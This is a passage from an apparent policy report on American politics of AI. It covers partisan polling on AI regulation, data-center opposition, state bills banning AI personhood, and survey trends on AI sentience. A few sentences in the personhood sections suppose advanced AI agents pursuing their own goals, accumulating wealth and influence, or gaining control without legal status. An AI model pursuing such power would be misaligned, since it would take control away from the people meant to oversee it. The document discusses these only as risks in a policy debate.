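| Annenberg: AI will affect the country negatively over ten years | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

Each survey contains both narrow and wide gaps, so much of the disagreement between them must come from what they asked.

### Why the gaps differ

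The party gap was larger when the institute's questions required a choice. The institute asked people to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under control, without giving any argument against them, and the average gap between the parties was under 4 points. Hardly anyone objects to an off switch, and people taking surveys tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. On six questions that required a choice between stricter oversight and a lighter alternative, the average gap was 10 points, and Democrats were more likely to choose the stricter option every time.

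But easy agreement doesn't explain the tie on required safety tests, since the institute gave respondents arguments for and against that bill. In a 2026 University of Maryland survey, 82 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats wanted the government to be able to audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. When a question describes a specific safety measure, Republicans often support it as much as Democrats do.

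In the summer of 2026, Annenberg instead asked people to judge how much the government, then under Trump, had regulated AI. Only 8 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans said it had regulated AI too much. Almost the entire gap between the parties came from people who said it had done about the right amount, 31 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats. A Republican who wants safety tests might choose that answer out of confidence in the president. Republicans and Democrats in the same poll differed by only 5 points on whether AI would harm the country.

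This explanation also fits the reversal in which party has less confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. According to Pew Research Center, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024, and by February 2026 the figures were 61 and 74 percent. Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States. In a March 2025 survey that Anderson and Bishop (2025) describe in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33 percent trusted the European Union and 54 percent the United States.

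Naming a politician widens the party gap much further. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, a gap of 7 points. But 86 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, a gap of 68 points. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of his handling of AI, though, and 42 percent weren't sure, while 77 percent approved of his performance overall.

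The Annenberg Public Policy Center found something similar in the spring when it asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On regulating AI, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. The center's release noted that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested. But the spring edition of the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the gap on prescription drug costs was only a point wider, so AI hardly stands out.

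The institute's questions may contain a weaker cue of the same kind. Support for testing was 9 points higher among Republicans than Democrats when the question described work the federal government was already doing with AI companies. Support was almost equal when the question mentioned White House officials, and 12 points higher among Democrats when the question offered the drug-style review without saying whose plan it was. Democrats may have been reacting to Trump's administration. But the questions also differ in other ways, and the one on existing tests stressed national security, which tends to appeal to Republicans.

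Competition with China can also divide people who agree about the danger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would put protecting the public interest first. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

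The effect depends on how the question describes the trade-off. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. The Politico question mentioned falling behind, which the phrase "careful approach" doesn't suggest. Rivalry with China can even raise Republican support for some rules. In the institute's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats wanted to restrict AI exports to China, Russia and other adversaries.

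The type of panel could matter too. The institute used an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer to take surveys. Annenberg used a probability panel, for which researchers invite randomly chosen people. Opt-in samples can be biased if volunteers differ from other people in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

The institute's age results suggest that its sample was unusual. Concern about AI rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and older. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of people under 30 but only 30 percent of those 65 and older expected AI to affect the country negatively. The questions differ, but it is odd that the age pattern reverses. This doesn't show that the institute's party figures are wrong, and *Trump and AI*, another poll based on web panels, found one of the widest party gaps.

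Polls that ask nearly the same question can produce different totals. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reported a June poll of 2,585 people in which 45 percent of registered voters said there was too little government regulation of AI, compared with 68 percent in Annenberg's poll. About 19 percent of respondents in the June poll gave none of the three main answers, while almost everyone in Annenberg's chose one. Excluding those who chose none from both polls raises the figures to 56 and 69 percent, which narrows the gap from 23 points to 13.

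A sponsor's interests may also affect a poll. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about an urgent need, and support from both parties strengthens its case. The institute published every question and result, so anyone can check its claims. Its interest is easier to see in what it chose to highlight, because the report's chart of 15 partisan comparisons leaves out four questions on oversight with party gaps of 8 to 17 points.

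Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), another sponsor that campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed only Republican voters and found that 71 percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. In the institute's poll, 62 percent of Republicans preferred required government reviews to voluntary ones. ARI asked about independent rather than government testing and offered a third option, no testing standards, which may have made a legal requirement look like the moderate choice. Still, the University of Maryland's results make it unlikely that sponsors simply invented Republican support for safety rules.

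The content of the question therefore seems to explain more than the panel or the sponsor does. To measure the panel's effect, a pollster would have to ask an opt-in sample Annenberg's question in the same week.

### Data centers and state laws

Opinion has changed fastest on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and the summer, and found that opposition to a new data center nearby rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. Since both parties moved in the same direction, the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 18 points to 15.

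Other pollsters found gaps of similar size but disagreed about which party had moved more. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reported a July poll in which 53 percent of Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, and said hostility had grown faster among Democrats. In August, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) found that 56 percent of people planning to vote Democratic and 44 percent of those planning to vote Republican would rather leave land undeveloped than have a data center on it. ITIF is a think tank that generally supports the technology industry, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition.

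Seb Wride, the pollster who ran ITIF's survey, thinks people oppose data centers partly because they worry about AI in general. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that opposition rose by 12 points while views of AI's overall effect and of regulation barely changed, which casts doubt on general worry about AI as the reason for the recent rise. Opposition may instead have risen because people heard more about electricity bills and water.

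Safety rules seem to make data centers more acceptable. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a local ban and data centers with no AI regulation, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. The parties still differed, with 44 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans choosing the ban. The safety option also included protections for workers, so people may have been responding to those.

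Preemption is unpopular with both parties. The institute found that only 16 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. The most common answer in each party was that states should be free to regulate until Congress passes a law. But in Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure. The share choosing the states was the same in both parties. A federal law that set safety standards and replaced state rules might therefore be much more popular than one that only banned state rules.

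### How opinion has changed

Republicans used to be the more worried party. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop. The Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent. The parties were level in 2025 because Democrats had become more concerned and Republicans less so, a shift that a poll from that month alone would not have shown.

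*Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) reports a daily survey that began in April 2024. An automated system asked 11 new people a day how much they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence," and it had collected 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, average support has been higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

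Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. His respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and don't perfectly represent the country. But a bias that stays the same from month to month matters less for a trend than for a single estimate. Democrats will soon take control of Congress, which will test Jones's idea. Democratic support for AI should recover somewhat if power is what matters, but keep falling if Democrats are instead following candidates who campaign against technology companies.

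Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their opinions of some AI companies. Harris, a polling company, gives well-known companies a reputation score each year. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap between the parties also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. For Anthropic it was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

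These are differences between scores, so they aren't comparable with the gaps in other polls, which are differences between percentages of people. They suggest that Republicans came to view much of the industry, but not every company in it, more favorably. Opinion of Anthropic may not have split by party because its dispute with Trump offset the general Republican shift toward AI companies, or because fewer people had a firm opinion of it.

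In the most recent polls, the parties appear to have moved further apart on how fast AI should develop. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. When an AP-NORC poll asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Between the two polls, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump opposed one.

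Zaller's model would predict this if Republicans had heard the president's position and accepted it. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability panel, so their figures for Republicans might have differed even in the same week. AP-NORC would need to repeat its question to show a trend. Even so, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

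Other polls from the fall found widespread concern but are less informative about party differences. Rasmussen Reports found that 64 percent of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61 percent in March, a change small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In early October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. Just before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent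 AI.

### Trust and salience

Voters haven't settled on a party to handle AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent said Democrats would do better and 46 percent said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Fox News asked people to pick a party, but when other polls let them reject both, many did. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

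Voters who distrust their own party on AI may be slower to adopt its position, unless they simply haven't heard it yet.

AI also matters less to most voters than their answers about its dangers suggest. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25 percent of the whole sample, did not rank AI in their top two.

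A month later, Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 4 percent of voters named AI as their first or second most important issue, compared with 6 percent for the environment and climate change. People who call extinction likely may be expressing general unease, may think it is so far off that current prices matter more, or may doubt that any politician could prevent it.

Pollsters get much higher figures when they ask about AI separately, as in the pre-election poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, but a voter can then call a dozen issues a major factor, while ranking requires choosing among them. When voters ranked issues in the summer, AI was still a minor one, and most voters had little reason to learn what either party proposed. Jain and his colleagues worry that it would take a crisis to change this.

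### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

Polls that ask whether people support regulation can miss disagreements about what it should do. The political scientist Sophie Borwein and four colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, they argue that AI could become politicized because it will benefit some people and hurt others, and that voters' beliefs about who wins and loses will shape any conflict.

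Borwein and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method for inferring hidden types of people from patterns in their survey answers. The researcher assumes that there are several types, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer then estimates the type sizes and probabilities that best fit the responses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two types of respondent, pessimists and optimists, in equal numbers. Among pessimists, 90 percent say that AI will replace workers and 80 percent say that it will harm consumers. Among optimists, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. The method assumes that answers are independent within each type, so 72 percent of pessimists (0.9 × 0.8) and 2 percent of optimists (0.2 × 0.1) would say both. Someone who gives both answers therefore has about a 97 percent chance of being a pessimist (72 out of every 74).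 The calculation works the same way with more questions and types.

Borwein and colleagues found that people fell into four groups, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. One group expected AI to help workers do their jobs and to bring consumers lower prices and better products. At the other extreme, a significant part of the public expected consumers to suffer and companies to replace workers. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation. More optimistic people preferred policies that would help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs were already correlated with party preferences, so the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

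This evidence differs from a poll on safety tests. A Democrat and a Republican could both tell a pollster they want more regulation, even if one hopes to stop layoffs and the other wants only to keep AI away from terrorists. They would discover their disagreement when Congress wrote a bill. But the study is about economic effects, and people who disagree about automation may still agree about losing control of AI. It also covers only one period in two countries. The number of types depends partly on the researchers' judgment, because adding another type usually fits the answers slightly better.

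*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, a related study by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, suggests more room for agreement. About 6,000 Americans and Canadians read about economic shocks caused by AI or by companies moving work abroad, then judged possible responses. The study was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the researchers randomly varied several features of the scenarios to see which ones affected people's answers. Northeastern University, where Beatrice Magistro teaches, reports that retraining was by far the most popular response to job losses from AI and had support across party lines.

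The two findings are compatible, because pessimists may like restrictions more than optimists do and still approve of retraining. Whether the parties fight over AI and jobs could then depend on which policy their leaders argue about. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project in which Magistro will survey 2,000 people in each of four rounds over 18 months. If the four types become more closely tied to party over that time, the surveys could detect sorting before it shows up in general questions about regulation.

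Evidence from other countries is thin and mostly doesn't measure party differences. In Canada, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. Canadian politicians may therefore misjudge what their voters fear. The polling firm Public First, which is separate from the American campaign network of the same name, surveyed people in several countries about data centers. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the strong opposition in the United States "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". If that is right, politicians elsewhere lack the local issue that American candidates have used to bring AI into their campaigns.

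## State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in at least twelve states have introduced bills to stop the law from treating AI as a person, and four states have enacted them. Republicans sponsored almost all of these bills, but most Democrats in the Oklahoma and Tennessee Houses voted for them too.

### From trees to chatbots

The first state ban on AI personhood was mostly about animals and nature. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, then a Republican state representative in Idaho, warned colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots, as Liebman recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Nichols introduced the bill as HB 647, and it became law as HB 720. Under the law, AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho." The law also protects corporations, cities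 and other bodies that the state already recognized.

Idaho's law changed little at first, because the state didn't treat AI as a person before. It mainly restricts judges, who could otherwise extend legal personhood to new kinds of entities. Animal advocates had asked New York courts to do this for two chimpanzees, and lost. An Idaho judge may not do it for a chimpanzee or an AI system, though the legislature could repeal the ban. The law also leaves open whether AI can be conscious, and Idaho could still outlaw cruelty to AI systems without making them persons.

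The following year Cole Christensen, a North Dakota Republican, proposed denying personhood to AI, animals, nature and corporations. Legislators replaced the prohibition with a definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Liebman argues that this definition does not forbid personhood as such, but Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) describes it as barring legal personhood for AI.

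A 2024 Utah law sponsored by Walt Brooks, a Republican, forbids government bodies to grant or recognize personhood in 11 categories, including AI, plants and the weather. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the list and its definitions, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. The Washington bill was a response to a November 2024 vote in Everett that gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Representative Hunter Abell, a Republican, introduced the bill three months later to oppose what Abell called "a radical, anti-development agenda."

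Most of the newer bills are about AI itself. Ohio's HB 469, sponsored by the Republican Thaddeus Claggett, would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and forbid the state to regard them as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings." It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin contain similar declarations.

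Idaho's law only denies AI systems personhood, while Ohio's bill would do two more things. First, it would bar AI agents from running a corporation, which is a legal person. Someone might still be able to set up such a corporation under Idaho's law. Second, it would declare that AI systems are not conscious, settling in law the main factual question behind AI welfare. This declaration would have little immediate effect, since no law makes an AI system's rights depend on whether it can feel. But it would prevent Ohio courts and agencies from acting on evidence that an AI system was suffering, even to give it much weaker protection than personhood.

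By contrast, Tennessee narrowed its bill. The version that Republicans Mark Pody and Michele Reneau introduced in 2025 also defined "life" and "human being", and counted the unborn as human beings from fertilization. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate cut the bill in April 2026 to a single provision, which excludes AI, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in Tennessee law. It became law that month.

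### How many states, and whose bills

Published counts of these bills differ. Rost's June 2026 essay counted at least nine states with bills and still listed Tennessee's as pending. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) counted twelve states with bills and four with laws, including North Dakota. On Liebman's stricter reading of the North Dakota law, only three states forbid AI personhood outright or exclude AI by name from a law written for that purpose.

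Two weeks after the AI Frontiers count, Representative Adrielle Camuel of Kentucky, a Democrat, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Kentucky may be the thirteenth state with such a bill. Only four states appear to have enacted a ban by December 2026, and most legislatures had finished their sessions well before then.

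| State | Lead sponsor | Main effect of the text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Tammy Nichols (Republican) | Bars personhood for AI, animals, nature and objects | Law, 2022 |
| North Dakota | Cole Christensen (Republican) | Defines "person" (introduced as a ban) | Law, 2023 |
| Utah | Walt Brooks (Republican) | Bars government bodies from granting or recognizing personhood in 11 categories | Law, 2024 |
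| Tennessee | Mark Pody and Michele Reneau (Republicans) | Excludes AI and machines from "person" | Law, 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Cody Maynard (Republican) | Bars personhood for AI and objects | Passed the House, not enacted |
| Washington | Hunter Abell (Republican) | Copies Utah's list | Not enacted |
| Missouri (SB 859) | Mike Moon (Republican) | Declares AI non-sentient, bars personhood, makes owners liable | Not enacted |
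| Ohio | Thaddeus Claggett (Republican) | Declares AI non-sentient, bars personhood, marriage, property and company office | Not enacted |
| Kentucky | Adrielle Camuel (Democrat) | Bars personhood and use of AI as a criminal shield | Announced September 2026 |

Claggett hopes that enough state bans will persuade Congress to pass a national one, as Kaste reported in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (2026). As of December, no member of Congress appears to have introduced such a bill.

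### Are the bans partisan?

Eight of the nine bills in the table have Republican lead sponsors. That is weaker evidence of partisanship than it looks, because seven of the eight come from chambers where Republicans hold, on average, about four-fifths of the seats. If sponsors were picked at random from those chambers, all seven would be Republicans about a fifth of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Washington's bill is stronger evidence, because a Republican sponsored it in a legislature that Democrats control.

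Floor votes suggest less division. Oklahoma's House passed its ban on AI personhood 94 to 2 in March 2026. Republicans held at most 81 of the 101 seats, so at least 13 Democrats voted yes. Democrat Amanda Clinton signed on as a coauthor the same day, according to PRIA's *Technology; personhood; artificial intelligence; effective date* (2026). The bill reached the Senate floor calendar but went no further.

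Tennessee's votes are harder to interpret. The ban on AI personhood passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 two days later, according to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker. The House has 75 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so at least 18 Democrats voted for the ban. The Senate has six Democrats, which matches the number of no votes and suggests a split along party lines. Both chambers voted on the same text, so Tennessee Democrats don't seem to have had a common position. The senators had started with a bill that defined the unborn as human beings, and some may still have associated it with abortion after an amendment removed that language.

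Given the lopsided vote on an issue that few voters care about, Democratic leaders in Oklahoma evidently hadn't made opposition a party position, and their members didn't expect a yes vote to hurt them much politically. The vote doesn't show that members had thought about the question or agreed with the sponsor's reasons. If 40 percent of legislators would oppose a ban after studying it, but only 5 in every 100 had studied it and the rest voted yes by default, the bill would pass 98 to 2 and the large potential opposition would be invisible. Support for California's safety bill SB 1047 likewise looked almost unanimous until companies campaigned against it.

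Hardly anyone has campaigned against the personhood bans. One exception is the Missouri Chamber of Commerce, whose representative testified against Moon's bill in March 2026. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reports that the Chamber found the wording unclear, feared that it would deter investment and thought it might conflict with President Trump's order against state AI laws. Moon, a Republican, answered that the bill would not violate the administration's wishes. Neither side argued that AI might deserve rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court, but it is an animal rights group.

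Organizations on the left also oppose AI personhood. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and shouldn't be designed so that they deserve it. Its signers include Susan Rice, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The declaration has 33 principles, so signing it doesn't prove strong feelings about any one of them. Move to Amend (2026), which campaigns to end constitutional rights for corporations, rejects such rights for AI "in the strongest possible terms," arguing that AI is an instrument of its corporate owners and that giving it rights would add to their power.

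So the bans began with Republicans but have not yet become a partisan issue. Kentucky will be a useful test, because Republicans there will have to decide what to do with a Democrat's ban.

### Backlash and belief

Liebman reads the Idaho and Utah laws as a backlash against efforts to win rights for animals, nature and conscious AI. Liebman says the laws' supporters share a conservative political and religious outlook, used dubious stories to create a moral panic, and misrepresented what the animal and environmental movements want. Liebman runs a law school program on justice for animals and is on one side of this dispute, but the sponsors' own examples and the timing of the Washington bill support the interpretation.

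It fits the newer bills less well, because there is no AI rights movement comparable to the one for animals, and sponsors in Ohio, Oklahoma and Tennessee talk mostly about the technology. In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Reneau cites AI systems running for office or heading companies, and people who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. These legislators are mostly trying to prevent a change that nobody has made yet. Christensen had a different fear, and told Bloomberg Law that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out Congress and the state legislatures.

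Religious belief connects many of the older and newer bills. Nichols wrote to the legal scholar Sital Kalantry that natural rights come from "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms." Pody wanted to separate machines from "God-created life." Claggett has cited *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made humans in his own image, and expects that AI will never become sentient.

In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) connects these views to abortion. Idaho and Utah both have laws that treat embryos as human beings for some purposes, and Brooks told Kalantry that "pre-birth entities are persons." Kalantry concludes that legislators in both states use membership of the human species as the test of personhood, which includes embryos and excludes AI. Corporations don't meet this test, so both states had to make an exception for them. A defender of the exception could argue that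 corporations consist of people and act through them, whereas an AI system might act without anyone directing it.

The bans are most likely to become partisan through this connection to abortion. The earlier Tennessee text covered both embryos and AI, and Democrats who will readily vote that a chatbot is not a person may refuse to vote for a definition of human life. But sponsors can avoid the problem by leaving embryos out, as the Tennessee Senate eventually did.

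Other reasons for banning AI personhood are not obviously partisan. Maynard told Straight Arrow News that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI" (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Camuel gives nearly the same reason in Kentucky. Protecting children also appeals to both parties, but a personhood ban would do little to protect them, since a teenager can become just as attached to a chatbot that is legally a machine.

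Legislators copy each other's bills, which also makes the movement look broader than it is. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all exclude the weather from personhood, a provision the three states did not come up with independently. Bills in a dozen states may reflect only a few original decisions, and one well-organized opponent could spread an opposing model bill almost as quickly.

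### The case for a ban

The strongest argument for a ban is that if an AI system were a legal person, like a corporation, its developers might not be liable for harm it caused. Kalantry opposes AI personhood for this reason but criticizes the sponsors' reasoning. Suppose a company sets up an AI trader as a separate legal person with $1 million of its own, and the trader defrauds investors of $50 million. The investors could recover 2 cents on the dollar from the AI, while the company kept its profits.

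Lawmakers could require AI systems to carry insurance, or let victims sue the developer in cases of fraud. Kalantry objects that nobody knows how much insurance would be enough, and that courts rarely hold owners liable for what their corporation does. AI Frontiers answers that lawmakers could create a limited legal status that keeps developers liable. That might work, but only if legislators get the details right while AI companies lobby them.

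The more serious weakness of the liability argument is that AI is not a person now, so companies cannot use its personhood to escape blame. A rule against the excuse itself may also work better than a ban on AI personhood. California, for example, forbids defendants to argue that an AI system acted autonomously. The law professor Michael Froomkin, who also thinks AI personhood would be a mistake, told Straight Arrow News that a more pressing problem is whether chatbots count as products or services, because different liability rules apply to each.

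Another reason to ban AI personhood is the power it could give AI systems and the companies that make them. An AI system that could own property and sign contracts might accumulate wealth at people's expense, and a company that could copy its AI systems a million times could create a million voters. This is the strongest reason for people who worry about AI safety to support a ban. AI Frontiers suggests narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting, and notes that a sufficiently powerful system might gain control without any legal status. But a narrow law would leave other rights open, and an AI system that couldn't vote could still gain a lot of influence by owning companies.

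The Institute for Family Studies, which also campaigns against federal preemption, makes the most developed conservative argument against AI personhood. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), written for the institute, begins with the American founders' idea of natural rights. On that view, people have a right to free speech because speaking freely is part of human nature, which God created. A machine has no such nature, so a government that gave it rights would be inventing them.

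Ehrett expects AI personhood to have four bad effects. It would protect companies from lawsuits and give developers more political power. It would make relationships with AI more respectable, and so reduce marriage and family life. And if people came to think that intelligence is what makes someone a person, they might think less of humans with disabilities. The last two are cultural predictions with little direct evidence. Anyone who would base AI's rights on its abilities should still answer the argument about disability, since some humans can do much less than a current chatbot.

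According to Ehrett, judges could recognize AI personhood in two ways. They could accept the kind of argument lawyers made in the chimpanzee cases, which cited the animals' self-awareness, planning and communication. AI systems now appear to have many of the same abilities. Judges could also draw on corporate speech law. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech even if the speaker isn't human.

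A state ban would keep that state's courts from recognizing AI as a legal person, but it would not stop a company from claiming free speech for its chatbot's output. That claim relies on the federal Constitution, which overrides state law, and on the company's own status as a corporation, which the bans preserve. Move to Amend makes a similar point from the left, warning that companies will use constitutional rights to resist regulation even if AI never becomes a person. Ehrett would prefer courts to treat AI as a tool and apply ordinary product liability law.

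### The case for waiting

A ban rules out small legal changes along with large ones. Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. The orthodox theory defines a legal person as anything to which the law gives rights or duties. The bundle theory treats personhood as a collection of separate legal abilities, such as owning property or being sued, and an entity may have some without the others. Under the bundle theory, an AI system could hold money for paying damages without being able to vote or marry.

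In Kaste's example of why someone might want this, an investor gives an AI agent control of a bank account and tells it to trade legally, but it trades on inside information. The investor forbade the crime, and the developer may not have been careless. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, calls such cases "a hole in the law" and thinks courts may need to separate an AI system's actions from its user's, as they do with employees who break company rules. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum thinks the law could already recognize AI systems as "limited-purpose legal persons" that can sue and be sued, though he would not hold today's models criminally responsible.

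According to AI Frontiers, the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an advanced AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them. If the agent could own these things, a court could take them away, which would give it a reason to obey the law even if it felt nothing. If their argument is right, some forms of personhood would improve AI safety, and banning personhood could make powerful systems harder to control.

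This theory concerns systems that may not exist yet, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody knows whether legal incentives would influence an AI system's behavior. Punishment also presents practical difficulties. Forrest asks how a court would try a model that exists in many places at once. Legislators could address the inside trader without creating a new kind of legal person by making its owner strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, as the law already does for some dangerous activities. This would compensate victims but might discourage people from using agents that are usually safe.

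The case for waiting is stronger with the declarations about consciousness. Ownership is a legal arrangement that a legislature can define, but a law can't make an AI system unconscious. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years. By that estimate, the sponsors are more likely to be right than wrong for the next decade, but it is a poor basis for a permanent declaration. The declaration also does almost nothing for the sponsors' other aims, since Missouri could make owners responsible for harm without mentioning sentience.

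Supporters can point out that any law can be repealed, but repeal takes a majority in both chambers and usually the governor's signature, and few politicians would want to campaign for the rights of machines. The choice is therefore partly about who should act first if AI changes. Without a ban, a judge could recognize some limited status and legislators could overrule it, but under a ban legislators would have to act first. Liebman wants judges to keep their traditional power to develop the law. Move to Amend, whose politics are very different from those of the Idaho sponsors, wants elected officials to decide.

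Rost suggests a law that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, which would meet some of these objections. Sponsors who mainly want to keep companies liable could accept this limit without giving up anything they need now. Sponsors who believe that only humans bear God's image have no reason to accept it, because on that view AI still won't qualify for personhood in ten years.

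## Public views on AI sentience and rights

Some legislators want the law to declare AI non-sentient, and more American adults think that AI isn't yet sentient than think it is, though many are unsure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a survey from late 2024 in which 45 percent of American adults said that no sentient AI existed yet, 17 percent said that it did, and 38 percent weren't sure.

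### The AIMS survey since 2021

These figures come from the nonprofit Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute asked new samples of 1,099 to 1,344 adults the same questions in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Respondents first read a definition of sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

The share of people who think some AI is already sentient was 18 percent in 2021 and 17 percent in November 2026, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). Concern for sentient AI, if it ever exists, has fallen. The table combines figures from that release, the institute's earlier results, and Gault's *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026). The "moral circle" means the beings whose interests count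 morally.

| Share who agree | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AI | 59% | 58% | 51% |
| Sentient AI belongs in the moral circle | 48% | 45% | 37% |
| The world should ban the development of sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 69% |

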